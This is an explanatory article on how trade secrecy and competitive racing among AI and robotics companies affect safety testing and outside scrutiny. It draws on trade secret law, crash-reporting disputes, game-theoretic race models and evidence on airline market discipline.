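# Commercial secrecy, rushed development and safety in AI and robotics markets

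## Trade secrets, development schedules and outside scrutiny

Companies that build AI systems and robots generally want to release products before their rivals do and keep those rivals from learning how the products work. Companies in other industries have long done the same. These practices have become a matter of safety policy because AI systems and robots operate on roads, in warehouses and on computer networks used by people who didn't choose to buy them, and who bear some of the harm when something goes wrong. Economists call a harm or benefit to someone who is neither the buyer nor the seller an externality.

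Critics of the industry argue that rushing to release products shortens safety work, and that commercial secrecy keeps outsiders from noticing. Defenders answer that competition rewards safe products and that secrecy protects investment and security. Who is right depends partly on law and partly on engineering practice.

### What makes information a trade secret

A trade secret is information that is valuable because rivals do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The international standard comes from TRIPS, the agreement on intellectual property that binds members of the WTO (World Trade Organization). Article 39 protects information that meets three conditions:

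- It is secret: people in the circles that normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily get hold of it.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

*Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) repeats these conditions. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the directive follows the wording of Article 39 precisely.

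In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let owners bring civil trade secret cases in federal court and amended the 1996 definition of a trade secret. The amended text, in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers "all forms and types of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic, or engineering information" and puts secrecy and value in a single clause. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states, lists them separately, so jurors there consider three elements much like those in TRIPS. The 2016 Act also changed the secrecy test, which had required that the public be unaware of the information. The test is now whether someone who could profit from the information already knows it or could easily find it out. A control technique that every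 robotics engineer knows is therefore not a trade secret, even if few other people know it.

None of the three conditions for a trade secret concerns safety. Records of failed braking tests can qualify, just as the formula for a better battery can, provided that competitors would gain from reading them and the company has kept them secret.

Trade secret law forbids theft, bribery, espionage and breach of a duty of confidence, but it allows a rival to discover the same thing independently. A rival may also buy the product and take it apart, unless (in Europe) a valid contract forbids it. The EU directive also shields journalists exercising press freedom and people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest, and it does not override laws that require companies to give information to the authorities or publish it. American companies can sometimes challenge compulsory publication as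 a taking of their property.

Unlike a trade secret, a patent requires disclosure. Under TRIPS, the applicant must describe the invention clearly enough for a skilled person to carry it out. In return, the owner can stop others from making, using or selling it, even if they invented it independently, for at least twenty years from filing. After that, anyone may use it. A trade secret needs no application and has no expiry date, but its protection ends permanently once the information becomes generally known.

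Cunningham and Kapacinskaite (2025), in *Keeping Invention Confidential*, note that a company can use and protect a secret immediately, without waiting for a government office, which makes secrecy attractive to firms that want to reach the market quickly. Secrecy also covers things that patents don't, such as customer lists and failed experiments. They cite a survey in which 52% of American firms that do research and development rated trade secrets important for protecting their intellectual property, more than twice the share that said the same of patents.

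### What AI and robotics companies keep back

An AI developer's most obvious secret is its model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists other information that could meet the legal definition of a trade secret: model architecture, training data, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability might count. Equivalents for robotics companies include control software, sensor designs, simulation results and logs of when a human had to step in.

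*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen AI developers on 100 indicators of openness, and the average score was about 40. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models and what effects that use has. They disclosed more about test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, which matters because prior exposure to the questions inflates a model's score.

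A company may score low for reasons other than protecting trade secrets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, accepts that developers have legitimate reasons, including security, to withhold details of training data, but adds that withholding them can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Outsiders usually cannot tell which reason applies. As Hattingh observes, often only a court case settles whether something is a trade secret, and until then a company has a strong incentive to treat a doubtful claim as valid.

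Companies protect their secrets with non-disclosure agreements, which bind employees, suppliers and sometimes the outside experts who test a product. They also restrict who inside the firm can see what, and may redact sensitive passages from documents they have to publish.

Companies can also give information to a regulator as confidential business information, on condition that it is withheld from the public. The regulator can still act on it, but researchers, reporters and customers cannot. An order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator of vehicle safety, requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, the order as amended in June 2025 lets companies claim confidentiality for three fields: the software version, whether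 the car was operating in the conditions its maker designed it for, and the written account of what happened.

Tesla claimed confidentiality for the written account of every crash of its Austin robotaxis, arguing that competitors could use the reports to gauge its progress. In 2026 it released all seventeen accounts. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* found that many of the crashes were plainly the fault of other drivers, who had run into a stationary Tesla. In two others, a remote operator had taken control of a stuck car and driven it into a fence or a barricade. The redactions had therefore hidden evidence both for and against the company. Other operators, including Waymo and Zoox, had published detailed accounts all along, which weakens the argument that disclosure would do any company too much competitive harm.

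### From design to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the making of a general-purpose AI model into six overlapping stages. Developers first collect and clean data. Filtering out certain material at this stage is a safety measure, since it can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological weapons. In pre-training, developers run tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's weights until it has learned the patterns in the data. In post-training, they reward good answers and penalise bad ones, alternating this with tests until the model meets their specification. They then build the model into a product with an interface, tools and filters that block harmful requests. Finally, they release the product, then monitor and update it.

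Developers do their most intensive safety testing when a model is nearly finished but not yet released. Staff measure whether the model can help with a cyberattack, for example, and red-teamers, who play the part of attackers, try to get round its safeguards. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, may also bring in third-party evaluators, independent organisations that test models or examine safety practices. Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the risks they test for and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. They report their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model and describes its capabilities, safety tests and known faults.

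Safety testing comes at the end of development, so earlier delays can leave less time for it. A developer that is running late cannot easily shorten pre-training without weakening the model, but it can trim the weeks of testing before an announced launch. Automated tests may still run in full, while slower work is more likely to be cut short. Outside evaluators may get days instead of weeks, red-teamers may have less time to devise new attacks, and a fault found just before launch may get a quick patch without a second round of tests.

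More time for testing would not reveal every problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and how they behave in use. It cites a study in which language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well as more reliable models on standard benchmarks. Testing before public release can also come too late if the developer's staff already use the model.

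Robot development follows a different sequence. For a wheeled robot that carries shelves around a warehouse, engineers start with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the robot could hurt someone, for example by crushing a foot, dropping its load or catching fire while charging. From this they derive requirements, such as the distance within which the robot must stop when a person steps in front of it. They design the hardware and software to meet those requirements, try the design in simulation and build prototypes. They then run physical tests, including long endurance runs and trials where they deliberately disable a sensor to see what the robot does. Depending on the product and the country, an outside body may certify it. Human supervisors then oversee a pilot. Each new site needs its own risk assessment, because a robot that is harmless behind a fence may be dangerous beside a walkway.

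Safety work therefore continues throughout a robot's development, and a compressed schedule can weaken it early or late. If a rushed hazard analysis misses a danger, later tests will not cover it. If developers cut endurance runs, they lose the chance to see wear and rare combinations of faults. During the pilot, they may be tempted to withdraw the human supervisors early. Fixing a flaw found late also costs more than it does in software, since a badly placed sensor may require new parts and a recall. An AI developer can often change a hosted model within hours, but if it has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies others have downloaded.

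### Who checks from outside

External scrutiny means examination of a product's safety by anyone outside the company. The people who do it need to see quite different things.

Regulators depend heavily on companies for prompt incident reports and, when something looks wrong, for the test records and software behind them. NHTSA opened an inquiry with a 2025 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, because it had identified numerous crash reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes.

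Auditors and third-party evaluators need deeper access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose letting them examine model internals, training processes and governance records and interview staff, with more access for audits meant to provide more confidence. They also argue that many of these details should stay confidential, and that an auditor under a strict non-disclosure agreement can examine them on everyone else's behalf. By their account, most outside assessments of AI in January 2026 still relied on public information and publicly available products. Developers who granted more access did so through individual contracts whose terms were rarely public, and they could influence the timing, scope and outcome of the work.

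Academic researchers can learn a lot from a product that anyone can buy. But they also need a company's methods, in enough detail to repeat its tests, to check its safety claims. They cannot build a comparable model themselves because a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Courts can compel a company to produce internal documents, but normally only after someone has been harmed and sued. The claimant then has to link the injury to a particular design choice, which is hard when the company's risk management is not public and several firms contributed to the product.

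Journalists work from public records, leaked documents and employees willing to talk, and small details in these sources matter. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* matches Tesla's redacted reports on its driver-assistance systems, one at a time, with fatal crashes that the news had covered as ordinary accidents. This is possible only because the redactions leave some identifying details visible.

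Customers and investors mostly rely on what these others find. Their response makes up much of market discipline, the penalty that customers, investors and courts impose on a company whose product proves unsafe.

### Two claims about cause

Critics often run together two claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that competition reduces safety effort. A company that spends two more months on testing bears the whole cost in delayed sales, while much of the benefit may go to other people. The cost is greater where there is a first-mover advantage, meaning a lasting gain from releasing before rivals. If every company reasons this way, the result may be a race to the bottom, in which each cuts safety to keep up and all end up with less of it than they would have chosen together. This could happen even if companies cut their testing in full public view. Evidence for the claim has to show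 that safety effort falls as competitive pressure rises.

The other claim is that secrecy reduces outside scrutiny. This could be true even of a monopoly. Reduced scrutiny also doesn't directly show how safe the product is, since a careful company may be secretive.

Cunningham and Kapacinskaite studied secrecy in the American fracking industry, where drillers force chemical mixtures underground to release oil and gas. They looked at states that required companies to disclose the ingredients unless they could substantiate a trade secret. After the 2016 Act strengthened legal protection, the use of secret ingredients rose by 22 percentage points in the states whose own laws had been weaker, so the public learned less about what went into the wells. But the researchers found little evidence that companies were using secrecy to hide more toxic chemicals. The requirement to justify each claim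 may partly explain this, and the finding is a poor guide to industries where nobody checks such claims.

Secrecy and competition may reinforce each other. If buyers cannot see how thoroughly companies test their products, a company can save money by testing less without losing customers, and those that test carefully have trouble charging more for it. Fierce competition also makes secrets more valuable. A company that does not know how far ahead its rivals are may assume the worst and rush. But secrecy might also slow a race by making leaders harder to copy, and competition might push companies to publish their safety results as advertising.

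Four views have grown up around these claims, and a person can consistently hold more than one of them:

- Competition cuts safety, because a company that holds a product back for more tests loses customers to one that does not.
- Competition protects safety, since buyers, investors and courts punish the maker of a dangerous product and its rivals stand ready to take the business.
- Secrecy hides hazards by keeping test results and accident records from the people most likely to spot a fault in them.
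- Secrecy serves legitimate ends: it lets companies earn back what they spend on research, and it keeps model weights and details of security weaknesses away from thieves and attackers.

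## The view that competition pushes companies to cut safety

Researchers have built mathematical models of the race to the bottom since 2013, and economists published several new ones in 2026. The models make the argument precise enough to check and show which market conditions it requires.

### A race between equal teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI, which is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

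Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. A team does not care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to companies and suggests that e might be low if the first-mover advantage is weak or if a disaster could threaten the wider economy, on which the losers also depend.

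Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping on precautions. In the simplest version of the model, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues argue that real AI researchers are in a similar position, because they know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is.

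Since the teams are alike, the task is to find a single level of safety at which no team would gain by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Suppose every team has chosen safety level s, and one considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

- **Gain:** The team's chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning gives it an expected payoff of s, while losing gives it s(1 − e), so winning is worth se more. The expected gain is εse/μ.
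- **Cost:** The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now less likely to be safe by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.

In equilibrium the two are equal, so se/μ = 1/n and therefore s = μ/(ne). If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. This matches the result in the paper.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both chose complete safety (s = 1), each would win half the time and have an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one team then cut its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise to 59.5% and its expected payoff to about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut. When both reach 0.5, each has an expected payoff of 0.25, half of what it would have had if neither had cut. They stop there because a team that cut further, to 0.4, would lower its expected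 payoff to 0.24.

With five teams, each chooses s = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount as before, but the cut adds to the risk of disaster only if that team wins, which now happens one time in five. Teams choose much more safety when rivalry is milder. If e falls to 0.5, each team chooses complete safety in a race between two, and s = 0.4 in a race among five.

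In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams to a race can make a disaster less likely. This happens when each team knows its own capability but not the others', and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win a crowded race. Teams in the model also take more risks when they can see each other's capabilities, a result that defenders of secrecy can cite.

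### Racing for a prize with negative value

Companies have limited budgets, so what they spend on speed they cannot spend on safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled this choice for firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, spending on speed raises a firm's chance of getting there first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe once it arrives.

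A company that controls the whole pool would reach AGI sooner if it moved staff from safety to speed, but it would have been first anyway. If a rival holds half the pool, the same move also lowers the rival's chance of getting there first. Each company is also less likely to be the one that builds AGI, so its safety work is less likely to matter.

In the model, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for firms only if there are fewer of them than a critical market size. Above that size, they race even though the expected value is negative. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

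As an invented example, suppose AGI would earn the winner 100, every company would lose 200 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. The expected value of AGI, even to the winner, is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. Two companies would both be better off if nobody built it. If both race, each expects −50, because it has a 50% chance of winning but bears the full risk of catastrophe. But a company that drops out while its rival carries on expects −80. Even if its departure cut the chance of catastrophe to 30%, it would expect −60, so it stays in.

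*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of when companies deploy their systems. In the model, a company suffers the same harm from a catastrophe whichever company causes it, so the harm cancels out when the company decides when to deploy, and the prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't make it wait. This is an extreme case. A company that expected to suffer more from a catastrophe it caused itself, for instance because courts would hold it liable, would have some reason to wait.

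The critical market size also matters for policy. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they spend part of the extra money on safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are many. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita adds that AI executives who ask for regulation while spending billions on development may be consistent, since a rule that binds everyone would relieve the pressure on each of them.

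### Releasing now or testing first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that have each developed an AI product that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its product immediately, or test it for one period and then decide whether to release it. A safe product earns a profit, but an unsafe one causes an accident, after which the firm pays damages and withdraws it.

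The tests never fail a safe product, but they miss some unsafe ones. If half of all products are unsafe and the tests catch 80% of these, one in six of the products that pass is still unsafe. AI companies build on similar methods, so if one of the two products has a fault, the other is more likely to have one too. Finally, a firm that releases first keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives.

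Choi and colleagues concentrate on products that lose money on average if a firm releases them untested and sells them for only one period. If untested products made money in that period, even cooperating firms would release them at once. If tests catch every fault, the two firms would earn the most in total if both tested first. But each is tempted to release early, because it will have a larger share of the market later if both products prove safe.

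It helps to put numbers into the model. Let the damages from an accident equal one period's profit from a safe product, let the correlation be 0.5, and let a first mover keep 70% of the market:

- If each product has a 52% chance of being unsafe, a firm that releases alone loses 0.04 on average in the first period but gains 0.07 from its later market share. Both firms release at once.
- At 55%, the loss is 0.10 and the gain about 0.065, so releasing alone does not pay. It does pay if the rival is releasing too, because the firms then split the market and each bears only half the loss. Both may release, or both may wait. Choi and colleagues attribute the first outcome to "fear of missing out".
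- At 60%, the gain is smaller than even half the loss, and both firms wait.

Firms have another reason to delay release when tests are imperfect. Releasing a product reveals faults that the tests missed, and because the two products' risks are correlated, a firm can learn about its own product by watching its rival's. Each firm would therefore prefer the other to release first. As a result, one or both may delay, although their joint profit would be higher if both released early.

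The outcome therefore changes as the products become riskier. Suppose a first mover keeps 75% of the market and damages again equal profit. If the chance that a product is unsafe is between 50% and 60%, a race to the bottom can occur, because the possible gain in market share outweighs the likely loss from early release. Between 60% and about 73%, the problem is too little entry, because the likely loss is large enough that each firm would rather its rival bear it. Above that, competition causes no distortion, because early release is so likely to fail that the firms wouldn't choose it even if they cooperated.

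These ranges show where each problem can occur, but whether it does also depends on how accurate the tests are and how strong the correlation is. Choi and colleagues also assume that when two outcomes are possible, the firms settle on the one that is better for both. Without this assumption, fear of missing out can produce a race to the bottom in the middle range too.

"Too little" entry here means too little to maximize the firms' joint profit. If an accident would do enormous damage to other people, society is usually better off when both firms wait, so the problem is then the race to the bottom. That race becomes more likely as the first-mover advantage grows and the products become more alike. Choi and colleagues point out that the same reasoning applies to autonomous vehicles, whose makers also rely on similar technology and learn about some risks only on the road.

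Liability can correct part of the problem. Let C be the benefit to consumers for each unit of the firm's profit, D the total damage from an accident and L the part the firm has to pay. The firm weighs a profit of 1 against a loss of L, while society weighs a benefit of 1 + C against a loss of D. The firm's best choice is always the best choice for society if L = D/(1 + C). For example, if consumers gain 3 for every 1 of profit and an accident does damage of 40, the firm should pay 10. If it had to pay the full 40, it would be too cautious, because it receives only a quarter of the benefit.

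This condition aligns the interests of a monopolist, or of two firms acting together, with society's. Two competing firms may still race, because each can take market share from the other. Choi and colleagues therefore also propose weakening the first-mover advantage, for example through public support for AI models whose weights anyone can download. Where that is not enough, they see a case for direct regulation. Firms in their model choose when to release but not how much to spend on safety, so the model supports the claim that competition shortens testing more than the claim that it shrinks safety budgets.

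### Cheaper computing power

Governments can influence a race by changing the price of what developers need. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning but may also make the system harder to keep safe.

Three numbers determine the result. α measures how quickly safety improves with the computing power a developer devotes to it, β measures the same for performance, and θ measures how much each improvement in performance reduces safety. Jensen and colleagues found that when developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β, and otherwise makes one more likely.

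Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer quadruples its computing power without changing how it divides it. If θ = 2, the odds that it avoids a disaster fall by half. If θ = 0.5, they rise by 41%. So whether cheap chips are good or bad for safety depends on θ, how hard it is to make more capable systems safe, which nobody has measured well.

The effect of a subsidy depends on its size and on who receives it. A small subsidy to one developer can make a disaster more likely. A very large one makes a disaster extremely unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often backfires. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer for many chosen parameter values but did not prove them in general.

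### How large the effect might be

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. If a lab goes slower, safety researchers have more time to learn how to control each new level of capability.

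Gan compared labs that race with labs under a common rule, which sets one pace for all of them so as to maximise their joint payoff:

| Scenario | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, with no prize for arriving early | 55 months | 12% |
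| Common rule for all labs | 69 months | 6% |

Three labs racing each other go faster for two reasons. A lab that arrives early is more likely to win the commercial prize. The labs also share the risk of catastrophe, so each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, an effect Gan calls the hazard externality.

The prize for speed and the externality multiply each other's effects, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. Removing only the prize lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If Gan removes the externality first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the prize accounts for only the remaining 39% of the improvement. The prize's share averages 65% across the two calculations.

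These figures depend heavily on their inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats them as illustrations. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and set the strength of the contest to produce that result, which partly explains the large role of the prize. When Gan lowered the chance of catastrophe in a race to 25%, a common rule still cut it to 4%, but the prize accounted for only 44% of the improvement on average. If the chance is below about 12%, no prize in the model is strong enough to make labs race at the assumed pace.

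According to Gan, surveys of AI researchers put the median estimated chance of a catastrophe at 5% to 10%. These estimates are not specific to a race at full speed, where the danger should be greater. The calculation is best read as showing how much racing would matter if advanced AI is very dangerous and more time for safety research would help a great deal.

### Why companies do not simply agree to slow down

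If a race leaves every company worse off, the companies have a reason to cooperate. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, examined when such cooperation might succeed in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They describe safety as a collective action problem, in which each company would accept the disadvantages of being careful if it could rely on the others to do the same.

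They identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- Companies trust each other.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and the others do not.
- A company gains little by cheating while the others cooperate.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Some of these factors correspond to quantities in the models. For example, a company gains little by cheating when the first-mover advantage is weak. Others are easier to influence directly. Askell and colleagues suggest correcting mistaken beliefs about AI development, collaborating on shared research problems, opening more of the development process to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. Correcting mistaken beliefs could help because a company that wrongly thinks its rivals are reckless may cut its own safety work.

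Models differ on how much one company can achieve by slowing down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its rivals sometimes slow down too, and all of them may benefit. In Gan's model, the benefit is more limited. If one of three labs adopts the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if the rule bound all three.

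In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. It sets no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that it would not slow the race. It could still reduce the danger if audits led companies to do more safety research. In the model, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe to 54%, even though the labs respond by speeding up development. A binding agreement on pace would do more, but it might conflict with competition law, and any company that secretly broke it would gain an advantage.

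### What the results depend on

All these models assume that taking safety precautions slows development. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, no team would gain by skimping on precautions if they did not lower its score. Jensen and colleagues make a similar point about products that sell only if they are safe. Few people will buy a self-driving car that often crashes, so its maker has little to gain by trading safety for performance.

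Some safety work earns back its cost because it also improves the product. Training a chatbot to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. Other work, such as spending several more weeks searching for rare but serious faults, mainly delays the launch. Competition is therefore likely to put the most pressure on precautions that customers would not notice.

The models also assume that winning is worth a lot. Choi and colleagues give several reasons why this may be true of AI. Early users provide data that improve the product, strong AI models help build their successors, and customers find switching inconvenient once an assistant has learned their habits. But Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the first-mover advantage in AI may be weak or absent. In many industries, companies that enter later do better because they can copy the leader's research and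 know more about what customers and regulators want.

Most of the pressure to cut safety disappears when there is no large reward for being first. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams choose complete safety once e falls to half of μ. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm with no first-mover advantage may even prefer to wait, hoping that its rival's product will fail and that it will then have the whole market to itself. Askell and colleagues note that AI development may be a race with no finish line, and that a leader far ahead in such a race has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

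Removing the third assumption, that much of the harm falls on others, makes a race less dangerous but does not necessarily end it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the teams regard a disaster as the worst possible outcome for themselves, and they still cut safety to win. In Gan's model, the labs still face a 33% chance of catastrophe when each counts all the danger that its own research adds.

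However, companies would race for a prize with negative expected value only if a catastrophe also hurt companies that stayed out. If it hurt only the company that caused it, any company could avoid the loss by dropping out. In the example with invented figures, dropping out would then be worth 0 instead of −80, and neither company would want to continue.

How much of the cost of harm companies already bear depends on their customers, the courts and regulators. Askell and colleagues argue that all three give AI companies weaker reasons to be careful than they give companies in most other industries, partly because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is. They also stress that a company that cares only about profit is a worst case, since the people who run and work for companies often care about the effects of what they build.

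## The view that competition rewards safe products

Defenders of competition think that customers, investors and courts give companies stronger reasons to be careful than those in the race models. Viscusi (1985), in *Market Incentives for Safety*, argued that market forces do more than government rules to make products and workplaces safer, and that they fail to create effective incentives in only a minority of situations. A company that sells a dangerous product risks losing years of future business, and this risk is greater when customers can switch to a competitor.

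### Future profit as a guarantee

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the threat of losing future sales is enough to make a firm keep its promises about quality. They assumed that no court enforces those promises and that managers care only about money. In their model, customers can check before buying only that a product meets some minimum quality. Afterwards they tell each other what they got, and if a firm cheated, nobody pays it for high quality again.

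A firm can make a one-off gain by charging for high quality and delivering low quality. It will resist doing so only if the future profit it would lose is worth more than that gain. Under perfect competition, the price only just covers the cost of a good product, so the firm has no such profit to lose and always cheats. Buyers expect this and refuse to pay for anything above minimum quality. To get high quality, they have to pay a premium, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money". The premium also makes cheating more tempting, but a firm that cheats collects it only once instead of in every period.

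In this model every buyer learns about the cheating, which is often unrealistic. A simple extension adds a probability q that buyers find out. Let π be the yearly profit that depends on the firm's good name, r the interest rate and G the one-off gain from cutting corners. A profit of π every year is worth π/r today, so the firm keeps quality up if

qπ/r ≥ G

Suppose π = 10, r = 0.1, q = 0.5 and G = 30. The expected loss from cutting corners is 0.5 × 10/0.1 = 50, which is more than 30, so the firm stays careful. If new rivals force prices down and halve π, the expected loss falls to 25 and the firm cuts corners, even though its customers are as alert as before. Secrecy can have the same effect by lowering q. If π stays at 10 but q falls to 0.25, the expected loss is again 25.

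Late discovery also weakens the incentive to be safe. As Savage points out in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, an airline that becomes careless may go several years without a visible rise in crashes. With the original figures, if customers find out five years late, the expected loss is worth 31 today, which is just enough to stop the firm from cutting corners. With a six-year delay, it is worth 28, and the firm cuts corners.

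Klein and Leffler argue that rivals will not compete the premium away by cutting prices, because buyers who know roughly what good quality costs will distrust a seller who charges much less. To win customers, a new firm must instead spend on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as advertising and a brand. This spending uses up the extra profit, but the firm still has that money at stake. An AI developer that has spent heavily on training a model is in a similar position, since the model earns much less if customers leave. However, few customers know what thorough testing costs, so they can't tell whether a low price reflects skimped testing or efficient engineering.

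The condition also assumes that a firm loses all its future profit when buyers find out, but a monopolist's customers may complain and still stay. In the original example, the firm remains careful only if discovery would cost it at least 60% of its future profit. Rivals make a loss of that size more likely by giving customers an alternative. The first few competitors may therefore strengthen market discipline, while later ones may weaken it by driving down π.

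Reputation doesn't protect quality when a firm has no future business to lose. Klein and Leffler show that if buyers know when a firm will stop trading, no premium can guarantee quality. Savage describes a related problem in airlines close to bankruptcy, which may save on safety now and leave creditors with the cost of a crash later. A company that believes its next release will decide who dominates the market has a different reason to discount its reputation, because G is then very large. Much of the disagreement between the reputation argument and the race models is about how large G is compared with the profits from staying in business.

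### How markets have punished airlines and aircraft makers

Aviation is a favourable case for market discipline because fatal crashes are widely reported and official investigators publish their causes. Rose (1992) explains in *Fear of Flying?* that if customers and insurers penalise unsafe airlines, airlines have a reason to spend more on safety than regulators require.

Passengers appear to penalize airlines only slightly for crashes. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) compared airlines' passenger numbers after a crash with the numbers expected without one. They found little or no effect before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and weak signs of one afterwards. Savage puts the loss they found at 10–15% of one month's traffic. The airlines' shares also lost an average of $4.5 million in total value per crash, which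 Borenstein and Zimmerman judged quite small relative to the total cost of a crash to society. Insurance covered most of the direct costs.

Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found that investors distinguish between crashes by cause. They studied 56 fatal crashes of American airliners between 1964 and 1979, according to *The Flight from Equity* (1987), an article in the American Enterprise Institute's journal *Regulation*. After the 31 crashes that officials blamed on pilot error, the airline's shares lost an average of 2.4% of their value, or $7.3 million. Shares did not react to the other 25. Mitchell and Maloney attributed about a third of the loss to higher insurance premiums and the rest to lost business and goodwill.

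In 1986, Andrew Chalk studied one airliner, the McDonnell Douglas DC-10. *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1987) looked at aircraft makers more generally. It found that when a crash raised doubts about the aircraft's soundness, its maker lost an average of $21.3 million in market value, about 3.8%. Chalk concluded that regulation and lawsuits could not account for the whole loss, so customers must have imposed part of it.

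These results support the claim that markets punish carelessness and not just bad luck. They provide less evidence on whether the punishment is large enough. If a crash caused by pilot error killed 100 people, a loss of $7.3 million would be $73,000 per death in the money of the time, on top of what insurers paid. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, found large share-price movements after accidents, but attributed them to investors treating airline shares as short-term investments. They concluded that the losses give airlines no direct motive to improve safety.

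An airline's crash can also hurt the rivals that are expected to profit from it. Savage cites a study of Taiwan between 1981 and 1999 in which an airline lost about 22% of its monthly passengers for two and a half months after a crash. Demand for other airlines also fell temporarily, by 5%, because some people stopped flying.

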